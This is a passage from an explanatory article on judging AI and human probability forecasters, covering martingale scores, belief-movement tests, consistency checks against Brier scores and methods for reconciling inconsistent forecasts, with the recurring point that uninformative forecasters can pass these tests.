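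The forecaster that learns every answer gets the worst M in the table. Its slope of −1 correctly shows that it started with meaningless guesses of 0.2 and 0.8, which a rational forecaster wouldn't have done. The forecaster that never moves started with the same guesses but gets an M of 0, because it never corrects them. The forecaster that adds 0.1 every time also gets 0, even though its updates are perfectly predictable, because the slope doesn't take the average update into account.

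### Entrenchment in six language models

He and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket. Other questions used opinions posted on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their views. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

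A model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. It was given no special instructions, a prompt to be critical of its own opinion, or a prompt to argue only for what it already believed. Because models often misreport their own confidence, He and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and put a probability on the answer after each step. Ratings from other judge models and two humans correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's (0.72 to 0.88), though each human rated only about 20 problems.

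With chain of thought, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. These are slopes per reasoning step, so at 0.037 the gap between forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 widens by about 0.02 with every step. The three negative scores all came from the conference papers, under the prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief, which should have made M positive. When models debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none was clearly different from zero.

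In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores (M) larger in absolute value also had worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, a setup with M near 0 had a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, while a setup with M near 0.04 scored worse than 0.25. He et al. didn't find this correlation for the conference papers, and they suggest that this is because acceptance decisions are noisy.

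They conclude that M can serve as a rough guide to accuracy where nobody knows the outcomes. That may be reasonable for forecasters like the ones they tested, which all revised their forecasts as they reasoned, but it doesn't follow for a forecaster whose M is 0 because its forecasts never change. Suppose a forecaster picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each question and never changes it. Its M is exactly 0, so the pattern among the models would suggest a Brier score slightly below 0.25, but its expected Brier score is 1/3. If a model instead writes down a first guess and then reasons without changing it, its M is also 0, and its final forecast is only as accurate as that guess.

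He and colleagues suggest using M as a training objective, and say it would be a good sign if the Brier score also improved. The easiest way for a model to bring M down to 0 is to stop updating its forecasts.

### Errors in reading the first forecast

A judge model reads beliefs with some error, and an error in the first reading affects both sides of the regression. If a model's forecast stays at 0.3 but the judge first reads it as 0.35, the second reading will be 0.3 on average, so the forecast will appear to drop by an average of 0.05. Errors in the first reading therefore tend to be followed by apparent changes in the opposite direction, which makes the slope negative.

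Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, calculate the size of the bias. For a rational forecaster, the measured slope tends towards

−σ² / (V + σ²),

where V is the variance of the true first forecasts and σ² is the variance of the reading errors. The same formula applies to a forecaster that never moves. If its forecasts have a variance of 0.04 and the reading errors have a variance of 0.01, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. An evaluator would conclude that the forecaster overreacts to news, when in fact it ignores all of it. If the forecaster gives 0.3 to every question, V is zero and the measured slope is −1.

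The bias pushes slopes down, so as long as the judge's errors at different steps are unrelated, it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

Akke and colleagues came across the problem while studying how language models choose scientific experiments. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best combination of ingredients in chemistry and biology problems. They picked a few experiments at a time and saw the results before picking more. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave each ingredient of being in the best combination.

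To remove the bias, Akke and colleagues used what statisticians call an instrument, which here means a quantity that is related to the first forecast but doesn't share its reading error. They chose the reading from one step earlier. With three readings in a row, b₁, b₂ and b₃, the corrected slope is

Cov(b₃ − b₂, b₁) / Cov(b₂, b₁),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. If the errors at different steps are unrelated, the error in b₁ has no effect on either covariance on average. Akke and colleagues checked this on a simulated rational agent with noise added to its beliefs. The ordinary slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that their formula predicts, and the corrected slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

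Even after the correction, the slopes for the real models were negative at every step. These models overreacted to new data, whereas those in the earlier study had become entrenched. The settings differed, since He and colleagues studied how beliefs change while a model reasons and left new outside evidence for later work.

The correction also restores the perfect score of 0 to a forecaster that never moves, provided its forecasts vary, because b₃ − b₂ is then only reading error and is unrelated to b₁. Akke and colleagues write that an agent can satisfy the martingale property and still do badly at its task.

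### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, test the size of updates as well as their direction. They define the movement of a forecast as the square of its change, and its uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. If a forecast goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

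(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Both sides multiply out to 2p² − 2pq − p + q. For a martingale, the expected value of q when the forecaster states p is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average, and the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This is true of every step, so it is also true of the total over any number of steps.

In the treaty example, the forecast of 0.3 goes to 0.6 after a yes vote, which has probability 0.4, and to 0.1 after a no vote, which has probability 0.6. The expected movement is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.06. The uncertainty starts at 0.21 and becomes 0.24 after a yes vote or 0.09 after a no vote. Its expected value after the vote is 0.15, so on average it also falls by 0.06. If a forecaster stays at 0.3, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both zero, so the identity still holds.

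Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores a piece of news will pass the test, because the same forecasts would be rational in a world where the news never came out. They see some benefit in this, since a reasonable person can fail to notice things, but they doubt that this excuses ignoring glaring evidence.

It is also hard to show that a forecaster moved too little on a single question. In one example, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and he has an even chance of avoiding one. As long as he does, a rational forecast rises slowly from 0.5 to 1. Over a 50-day campaign, the total movement, measured as the sum of squared daily changes, is then only about 0.005, compared with an average of 0.25 across all possible campaigns. Too much movement is easier to catch, because a rational forecaster who starts at 0.5 has less than a 5% chance of total movement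 above 2.69.

For larger sets of forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin average the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction, then divide by its standard error. If no forecast ever changes, the statistic is 0/0, and they note that their test needs beliefs that change. They also recommend using it only when the total movement is at least 3, so an evaluator who followed that advice would have no result for a forecaster that never moves.

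Once the outcomes are known, adding them as the last step lets the test catch some frozen forecasts. The movement of a frozen forecast on each question is then the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so its average is the Brier score. A forecaster frozen at 0.3 passes only if its average movement is 0.21, which requires 30% of the questions to turn out yes. But a forecaster frozen at 0.5 passes whatever the outcomes, because its last step always has a movement of 0.25 and removes 0.25 of uncertainty.

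People's forecasts tend to move too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied forecasts by more than 3,000 people of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement came close to matching the fall in uncertainty. A calibration check can miss excess movement. Someone who bases every forecast on the latest piece of news and forgets the rest can be calibrated on every date, but their forecasts will keep moving without becoming any more certain. A forecaster that always gives the base rate passes both the calibration check and the movement test.

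### When movement counts as knowledge

For a calibrated forecaster, movement measures how much it has learned. Its average squared error on questions with a forecast of p is p(1 − p), by the formula in the previous section with the calibration loss at zero. So a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score on any date is its expected uncertainty on that date, and the identity gives

expected Brier score now = initial uncertainty − expected movement so far.

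In the treaty example, the expected score is 0.21 before the vote and 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15 afterwards. These match the Brier scores of the base-rate forecaster and the sorting forecaster on the 100 questions in the previous section, and the movement of 0.06 equals the sorting forecaster's resolution. A calibrated forecaster's resolution on any date is its initial resolution plus its expected movement since then. A forecaster that never moves keeps its initial resolution, which is zero if it started at the base rate for every question.

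The martingale property doesn't guarantee calibration. For example, a forecaster could start at 0.3, ignore the committee and pick its next forecast at random, choosing 0.6 with probability 0.4 and 0.1 with probability 0.6. The table assumes that parliament ratifies 30% of such treaties.

| Forecaster starting at 0.3 | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty | Expected Brier score afterwards |
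|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Follows the committee vote | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Moves at random | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

An evaluator who required some movement would fail the forecaster that never moves but pass the one that moves at random, which has a worse Brier score. Without outcomes, the evaluator could not tell from the forecasts which forecaster moves at random and which follows the vote.

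*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) compares forecasts with outcomes for two versions of an AI agent that does research before forecasting. It tracks how their probabilities changed during research on 408 questions from three benchmarks. Brier scores generally improved between the first recorded forecast and the last, though one version improved very little over the final quarter of its research. For a calibrated agent, the improvement would equal the movement. An agent whose forecasts move much more than they improve is either changing them partly at random or started out badly calibrated.

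### Training a model not to drift

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained language models to satisfy the martingale property. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and had it write a long list of answers, sampling each letter according to the probabilities it assigned to the options. Because there are only a few options, they could read the probabilities for the next letter directly from the model, without a judge. The model's earlier letters contain no new information about the question, so its average probabilities for the tenth letter should match those for the first.

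On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions that test everyday knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five letters and then settled. Most of the drift went away when Kim and colleagues started the list with five "seed" answers that the model had given when they asked the question in the ordinary way.

They then fine-tuned the model so that its first answers would already match the later ones. From any point in the list, they let the model continue many times and average its probabilities for the letter one place ahead, two places ahead and so on up to six. Training compares a nearer average p with a further one q using the cross-entropy

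−Σ q(a) ln p(a),

where the sum runs over the answer options a. For a given q, this is smallest when p equals q. The training program treats q as a fixed target and adjusts the model only through p, so the early answers move towards the later ones. Kim and colleagues call this the self-consistency loss, and they prove that if all the averages are nearly equal, the model's probabilities are nearly a martingale. In their experiments, it greatly reduced the drift of both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

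The loss does not use the correct answer. If a model gives each of five options a probability of 0.2 at every place in the list, whatever the question, then p always equals q and training has nothing to correct. The same is true of a model that always answers A. In this setting a model is right to keep its forecast unchanged, because it receives no new information, so the quality of its answers depends entirely on what that forecast is.

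The trained models probably avoided uninformative answers because they could already answer most of the questions before training. Their targets were their own later answers, so nothing pulled them towards 0.2 for every option. The training was also light, as Kim and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights over two passes through the training data.

Accuracy had to be checked separately. With fine-tuning and five seed answers, Llama got 77% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, compared with 78% when asked normally. Its Brier score improved slightly, from 0.345 to 0.330. These scores use Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors on all the options, so a model that gave a probability of 0.2 to each of the five options would score 0.80.

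The results were worse for OLMo on TinyMMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. With fine-tuning and five seed answers, its Brier score was 0.718, worse than the 0.693 it got when asked normally. A model that assigned each option a probability of one quarter would have scored 0.75.

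## Whether more consistent AI forecasters are more accurate

Evaluators who use coherence tests usually know that an uninformative forecaster could pass them. They argue that among the forecasters people actually build, those that contradict themselves less tend to be more accurate. If so, evaluators could use consistency as a proxy for accuracy until the outcomes are known.

### The first tests

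Fluri and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2023, couldn't check whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate, because they chose questions that nobody could settle yet. They put 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4, the more capable model, did better on all four checks. On negation, GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9% of cases and GPT-3.5-turbo in 52.6%. On Bayes' rule, the hardest check, the rates were 58.8% and 68.6%.

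That comparison suggests that consistency rises with ability, but an uninformative forecaster would have been more consistent than both models. The Bayes check requires F(A if B) × F(B) to equal F(B if A) × F(A), and a forecaster that always says 0.5 gets 0.25 on both sides. It also passes the negation and paraphrase checks. The remaining check used forecasts of quantities in successive years, such as the 100-metre world record, which can't get slower. Repeating today's record for every year passes this check.

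Fluri and colleagues had better evidence on chess, where engines have a known playing strength. When Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, searched eight times as many positions before judging a board, its contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But after also testing Stockfish, another superhuman engine, they concluded that stronger engines aren't necessarily more consistent when their designs differ.

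Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made the suspects' criminal records better or worse. In only 5% of cases, the model switched from refusing bail to granting it when the record got worse. They attribute this consistency to the small number of facts in each case, which made it easy to apply a simple rule, and they add that the decisions aren't necessarily legally correct. A model that refused everyone bail would never make such a switch.

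### Ten checks compared with Brier scores

Paleka and colleagues made the first direct comparison of consistency with accuracy in AI forecasters. They tested eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with and without chain of thought, on two sets of questions that were settled in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. The first set had 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold, and the second had 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. For each of the ten checks, they built 200 groups of related questions from the first set and 300 from the second. They gave o1-preview only 50 groups per check because it was expensive.

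They then calculated the correlation between each forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations were less accurate. The table gives the results for the arbitrage metric, and its last column gives the results of the constant 0.5 forecaster from the earlier section.

| Check | Market questions | News questions | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
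| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | pass |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | pass |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | pass |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | pass |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | pass |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | pass |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | fail |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | fail |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | fail |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | pass |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The two conditional checks correlated most strongly with the Brier score, and Paleka and colleagues call them the best proxies for accuracy. The constant forecaster fails both. On the news questions, the average correlation with the Brier score is 0.70 for the three checks it fails and 0.03 for the seven it passes. The gap is smaller on the market questions, 0.63 against 0.41, because the "but" check correlated weakly with the score there.

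So the checks that a constant forecast can satisfy were also mostly the weaker guides to accuracy. Hedging may be one reason. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) mention in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that language models tend to hedge towards 0.5. A model that stays near 0.5 will easily pass the negation check, but that won't make it accurate. This could explain why the models that did better on negation forecast the news questions slightly less accurately, although the correlations alone can't confirm it.

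The frequentist metric gave higher overall correlations, 0.85 on the market questions and 0.66 on the news questions. Both metrics were tested on a small sample. Eight models with and without chain of thought make at most sixteen forecasters, and two versions of the same model are hardly independent. Even with sixteen independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.49 would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.8.

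Paleka and colleagues correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with the underlying models' error rates, matched as closely as they could, on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The correlation was 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for the ten consistency checks together on the arbitrage metric. These differences are far too small to establish with so few forecasters. MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting, was therefore nearly as good a guide to forecasting accuracy as the consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues accept that part of their correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. They also cite an earlier study that found little or no correlation between answering paraphrased questions alike and answering them correctly.

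### Forecasters missing from the sample

Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, such as the smallest Llama model without chain of thought. This was sound, because including a forecaster that was both very inaccurate and very inconsistent would have made their case look stronger than it was. A forecaster that always gives 0.5 scores exactly 0.25, so the rule wouldn't exclude it. But they tested only language models' attempts to answer the questions, not a constant forecast.

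Adding one uninformative forecaster can greatly change the correlation between Brier score and average violation. Suppose five forecasters have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, and average violations of 0.03, 0.05, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.06. The correlation between these invented figures is 0.80. Adding the constant forecaster (Brier score 0.25, average violation 0.042) lowers it to 0.50. Adding the equal-weights forecaster instead, which has the same Brier score and no violations, lowers it to −0.11.

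A stricter cut-off wouldn't solve the problem. On a set of questions with a base rate of 0.3, a forecaster could give 0.3 to every plain question and treat all the questions as independent. It would then give 0.7 to an event not happening, 0.09 to two events both happening and 0.51 to at least one of them happening. Its forecasts would satisfy all ten rules, and its Brier score would be 0.21, which is better than 0.25. In a scatter plot of violations against Brier scores, it would look like a mediocre but extremely consistent forecaster.

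Andrews and Sarkar's rank correlation on stock returns has the same gap, since all their forecasters were language models.

### A company's ranking of its own agents

FutureSearch reports a stronger relationship between consistency and accuracy with newer models. It used its own measure of consistency to compare nine agents on the 1,430 yes-or-no questions that all nine had answered in BTF-3, its benchmark of settled questions. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* lists 1,907 questions in the benchmark, 1,515 of them yes-or-no, but it takes the scores from FutureSearch's public page, so it isn't an independent check of them.

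FutureSearch's measure goes beyond coherence. The company says that today's best agents rarely fail simple logical checks outright. This may depend on the agent. Yuan and colleagues found that when a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search forecast an event and its opposite, the two probabilities typically added up to about 0.22 more or less than 1. FutureSearch is more interested in forecasts that are logically possible but make no sense together. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria.

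These forecasts are consistent with the laws of probability, so no Dutch book exists against them. One distribution that fits them assigns 0.07 to Russia invading Austria, 0.01 to it invading some other country but not Austria, and 0.92 to it invading no country. But they imply that if Russia invades any country, there is an 87.5% chance that Austria is among those invaded. FutureSearch would raise the 8% forecast for any invasion a little and cut the 7% forecast for Austria a lot.

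FutureSearch measures consistency by having a language model review each agent's forecasts in date order, group the related questions and change forecasts that don't fit together. An agent's score is the average change in its probabilities per question. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, had an average change of 0.96 percentage points, and the least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, had 2.04. These were also the most and least accurate of the nine agents, and the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

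FutureSearch could also distinguish 26 of the 36 pairs of agents with statistical confidence by their consistency, and 22 by their Brier scores. This advantage helps a developer who wants quick feedback only if the differences in consistency reflect differences in forecasting ability. A precise measure of something else, such as the number of words in each answer, might separate all 36 pairs.

The ranking has other weak points. Some of the nine agents are versions of the same model, so they aren't nine independent tests. FutureSearch says in *The shared world model behind every forecast* that most benchmark questions have no related questions to compare them with, so the reviewer leaves them alone and the averages come from a minority of the forecasts. The same page advertises the reviewing step as part of the forecaster FutureSearch offers customers, so the company has an interest in the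 result.

Claude Opus 5 also has a training cutoff of May 2026, closer to the questions' dates than any other agent's. FutureSearch looked for leaked answers in several ways and found none, but it calls this agent's ranking provisional. Leakage would affect the correlation as well as the ranking, because an agent that had learned the outcomes in training would be both accurate and consistent.

### Where the reviewer gets its judgment

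FutureSearch says that spotting the Austrian mistake takes no forecasting talent. But the reviewer does need to know enough about the world to see that Austria is an unlikely first target and that several other countries are likelier. A coherence check uses only logic, so this method is closer to asking a second forecaster and measuring the disagreement.

That helps explain the correlation. If the reviewer has good judgment, the agents it disagrees with most will tend to be the worst, and FutureSearch found that the reviewer's changes slightly improved every agent's average score. But the measure depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer and one of the agents were built on similar models, they might share the same mistakes, and the reviewer would leave those mistakes uncorrected.

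FutureSearch's argument assumes that an agent's forecasts are each reasonable, in which case, it says, "coherence is most of what is left to get right". The company thinks the best current agents meet this condition, unlike the agent that answers 50% to everything. It calls that agent consistent, which may be too generous. Giving 50% to an invasion of Austria and 50% to an invasion of at least one European country other than Ukraine implies that Austria is certain to be invaded if any of those countries is, and a competent reviewer should object to that.

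An uninformative forecaster is harder to detect when its answers all look sensible. It could look up how often countries invade their neighbours, governments lose elections and central banks cut interest rates, then give those frequencies as its forecasts without reading any news. A reviewer would find little to change. The forecaster would give invasions and interest-rate cuts different probabilities, but it would give the same probability of invasion in a year when war was imminent as in a quiet one. To notice this, the reviewer would need to know the news and judge how forecasts should respond to it.

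This matters most for distant questions, which are the reason for wanting the measure. FutureSearch's questions settle within weeks or months. The company argues that nothing in its method favours 30-day questions over 30-year ones. It calls consistency the best signal available for questions that nobody can grade in time, but declines to put "decade-horizon trust" in any single number. The method can run on 30-year questions, but nobody knows whether the correlation of 0.85 would hold for them, because the reviewer's sense of what is plausible is itself a forecast and has not been tested over 30 years.

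### Why consistency and accuracy go together in people

Psychologists have studied the same relationship in human judges. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, asked 268 people, from poker novices to experts, how often various three-card combinations come up in 1,000 deals. The combinations came in sets of three that covered every possibility, so each set of answers should have added up to 1,000. People whose answers to one set came closer to 1,000 tended to answer other sets more accurately. Of the 30 correlations for each group, 25 were clearly positive for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts.

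They used different answers for the two measurements, because using the same ones can produce a spurious correlation. When they simulated an older study of snooker forecasts with random answers, two of its three measures of incoherence still correlated with inaccuracy, at 0.19 and 0.24. Paleka and colleagues build their checks from the same questions they use for Brier scores, so their figures may include some of this effect.

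Zhu and colleagues explain the real part of the correlation with a simple model. To judge a probability, a person imagines or remembers N cases, counts the M cases in which the event happens, and answers (M + 1)/(N + 2). This formula pulls estimates from small samples towards 0.5. Using more cases makes the answers more accurate and more coherent, so people who think harder or have better memories do better on both.

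The model also covers a judge who draws no samples (N = 0), a case that Zhu and colleagues didn't simulate. This judge always answers 1/2. The table below, calculated from their formula, is for an event with a true probability of 0.2. The third column is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between 1 and the sum of the judge's answers for the event and its opposite, if the judge samples separately for each. The fourth is the average amount by which the sum of three answers that should add up to 1 exceeds 1.

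| Samples | Average answer | Gap, event and opposite | Excess, three-way set | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.218 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.174 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.162 |

Among judges with at least one sample, those with a smaller negation gap have better Brier scores. The judge with no samples, though, has the smallest gap and the worst score. The three-way set exposes this judge, as the "but" check exposes the constant forecaster, but the judge would pass if it learned to answer 1/3 when there are three options.

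Uninformative answers have passed a coherence test in real data. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, tested a way of combining many people's estimates that gives more weight to more coherent people. It usually helped, cutting the average error by as much as 38% compared with a plain average. But in experiments where 2,858 participants estimated probabilities about two species of turtle, accuracy got worse when the group grew from 25 to 100 and the weighting was very strong. Collins and colleagues traced this to four people who answered 0.50 to every question. Their answers happened to be coherent, so the method gave them a high weight, and a larger group was more likely to include one of them.

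Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) also had to deal with a "fifty–fifty blip", the cluster of forecasters who say 0.5 when they mean "I don't know". In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, weighting forecasts by their coherence improved on the plain average by up to 30%. According to Collins and colleagues, the weighting worked better without the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, because people who answer 0.5 to both satisfy that rule by accident.

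Collins and colleagues also found that weighting by coherence helped more when related questions were far apart in the questionnaire. Someone who sees "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon" and "Neil Armstrong was not the first man on the moon" together can give them probabilities that sum to 100% without knowing which is true. When dozens of other questions separate the two statements, the people who stay coherent are mostly those who know the answer. Coherence therefore indicates knowledge only when it is hard to achieve without knowing the answer.

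Consistency is always easy for a program. The equal-weights forecaster doesn't need to store its earlier answers, because it computes each one from the form of the question.

General skill with probability is different from knowledge of a subject. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) gave people a questionnaire on the rules of probability. Its results predicted participants' accuracy in three forecasting tournaments better than any other personal measure tested. The tournaments rewarded accuracy, so participants had a reason to care about it. A program that followed the rules perfectly would get full marks on the questionnaire, but it could still give the same forecast for every country's next election.

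### When developers select for consistency

All these correlations come from forecasters whose goal was accuracy. The models in the studies by Paleka's group and by FutureSearch hadn't been trained to pass the checks, and the poker experts, who were scored for coherence at the end, were also scored for accuracy. In those circumstances, general ability improves both consistency and accuracy, so each is a sign of the other. Once somebody rewards consistency itself, a forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more capable.

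Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy some consistency checks made the model more consistent on those checks but did not reliably make it more accurate. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target.

A developer can end up with uninformative forecasts without intending to cheat. In the sampling model above, raising the number of samples from 10 to 100 reduces the negation gap to 0.06 but takes ten times as much computation. Lowering the number to zero removes the gap and takes no computation. Training that rewards only a smaller gap does not favor taking more samples over taking none. Trying twenty sets of instructions and keeping the one that produces the most consistent forecasts creates the same pressure in a weaker form, and the developer may end up with the instructions that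 make the model most cautious.

FutureSearch plans to make its consistency measure a regular part of its evaluations. As long as the company also scores the agents against outcomes, it should notice if the two measures start to diverge. It couldn't notice this on ten-year questions until they resolved, and the only reason to trust a ranking of agents by consistency in the meantime would be a correlation measured before anyone selected agents for consistency.

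## What happens when forecasts are made consistent

A developer who finds contradictions in a set of forecasts can remove them by changing the numbers to any coherent set, including an uninformative one. A method for making forecasts consistent therefore needs to tie the new numbers to something the forecaster knows.

### Answering with the trader's prices

The arbitrage metric also provides a way to correct forecasts, because the trader's best prices obey the rule that the original forecasts broke. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program called ArbitrageForecaster that uses these prices as forecasts. When asked about an event, it writes the related questions for one check, gets a forecast on each from an ordinary language model, works out the trader's best prices, and answers with the price for the original question.

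On the negation and paraphrase checks, making forecasts consistent amounts to averaging them. A model that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite has in effect given the event two forecasts, 0.5 and 0.4. The trader's price of 0.449 is their average on a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The new forecast always lies between the two, but it can be worse than the better one. If the model gave the event 0.9 based on good evidence and then gave the opposite 0.5 for lack of evidence, the program would output 0.75.

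The program can be inconsistent even on the check it uses. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program then answers about 0.55 to the first wording and 0.65 to the second. Running the procedure again on its own output narrows the gap. But when the check uses a pair of questions, each round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds take 16 forecasts for a single answer. Because the procedure needs so many forecasts, Paleka and colleagues tried only GPT-4o-mini and the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks.

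Consistency improved on whichever check the program used, most for negation and least for expected evidence. Using negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But neither consistency on checks the program hadn't used nor its Brier score reliably improved.

Forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. A forecaster that always gives 0.5 fails the conditional check, where the trader's best price for P was 0.577. If ArbitrageForecaster applied that check to this forecaster, it would give 0.577 for every plain question. The trader's prices satisfy the rule exactly, but on 100 questions of which 30 turn out yes, the Brier score would worsen from 0.25 to about 0.287.

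### A reviewer that changes the forecasts

FutureSearch's reviewing step, which the company used to measure consistency, also produces a second set of forecasts that can be scored. The reviewer can move two conflicting forecasts by different amounts because it assesses which one is less plausible.

The company traces the idea to 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, filled in grids by hand showing how each future event would change the probability of the others. Somebody has to judge the entries, such as how much an invasion of one country would raise the chance of an invasion of another, because they can't be derived from logic.

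The reviewed forecasts had better Brier scores than the originals for all nine agents, and the improvement was statistically clear for four. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 0.0031, GPT-5.5 by 0.0027, GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.0026, and a version of GPT-5.5 running on its maker's agent software by 0.0017. The other five improved by between 0.0003 and 0.0014, which could be chance. The improvements are small, but 0.003 is about the gap between second and fourth place in the company's ranking.

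The average gain was 0.0048 among the forecasts that the reviewer changed, which implies that it changed roughly a third of all forecasts. The agents with the most to fix gained the most. All nine agents improved, but these are not nine independent results, because the agents answered the same questions and had the same reviewer. One good correction by the reviewer could help several agents at once.

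The procedure does not guarantee better forecasts. The reviewer could make forecasts agree by moving them all towards cautious values, and the consistency measure would not show that they had become less informative. The comparison with outcomes is the reason to trust the reviewer. In eight cases the reviewer settled on one number in its reasoning but recorded another, usually just the first digit, and FutureSearch corrected these before scoring.

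### A loss with three terms

Outcomes can also be used earlier, while a model is learning to reconcile forecasts. Yuan and colleagues trained a model this way on ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction markets and public databases. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. Each resulting cluster averaged about seven questions.

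GPT-5.1 then searched the web and forecast each question separately, with a written explanation. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read the whole cluster, including the forecasts and explanations, and produced a new forecast for every question.

Training adjusts the smaller model to reduce a single number, the loss, which is a weighted sum:

loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × distance from the original forecasts + 0.33 × inconsistency.

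- The Brier score covers only the original ForecastBench questions, because those are the ones with recorded outcomes.
- The distance is the average squared difference between the new forecasts and GPT-5.1's, over all the questions.
- The inconsistency of an event and its opposite, with forecasts a and b, is (a + b − 1)². For a set of alternatives it is the square of the amount by which the forecasts miss a total of 1. For a chain, it is the average amount by which a forecast exceeds that of the event it implies, multiplied by five.

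Suppose GPT-5.1 gave an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5. The table shows the three terms, before weighting, for some possible new pairs of probabilities.

| New forecasts | Inconsistency | Distance | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (no change) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
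| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The inconsistency term is zero for every pair that adds up to 1, so training on that term alone would not favor any of the last four rows over the others. A model could even bring the term to zero for a whole cluster without using the content of its questions, by giving 0.5 to the original question, its opposite and everything in the chain, and dividing the remaining 0.5 among the other alternatives.

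The distance term rules out most of these answers, since among the consistent pairs it is smallest for the nearest one, 0.6 and 0.4. But it lowers both forecasts by the same amount, whichever of them was wrong. If GPT-5.1's forecasts had been uninformative, the distance term would have kept the new forecasts close to them.

Only the Brier term depends on whether the event happened. Suppose that the training questions include many pairs like this one, which the model can't tell apart, and that the event happens in 80% of them. The total loss is then lowest when the forecasts are about 0.72 and 0.35, so nearly all the correction is to the second forecast. If the event happens in 50% of them, the loss is lowest at about 0.55 and 0.46, and most of the correction is to the first. The forecasts don't add up to exactly 1 in either case, because the distance term makes the total loss lower when a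 little of the contradiction remains.

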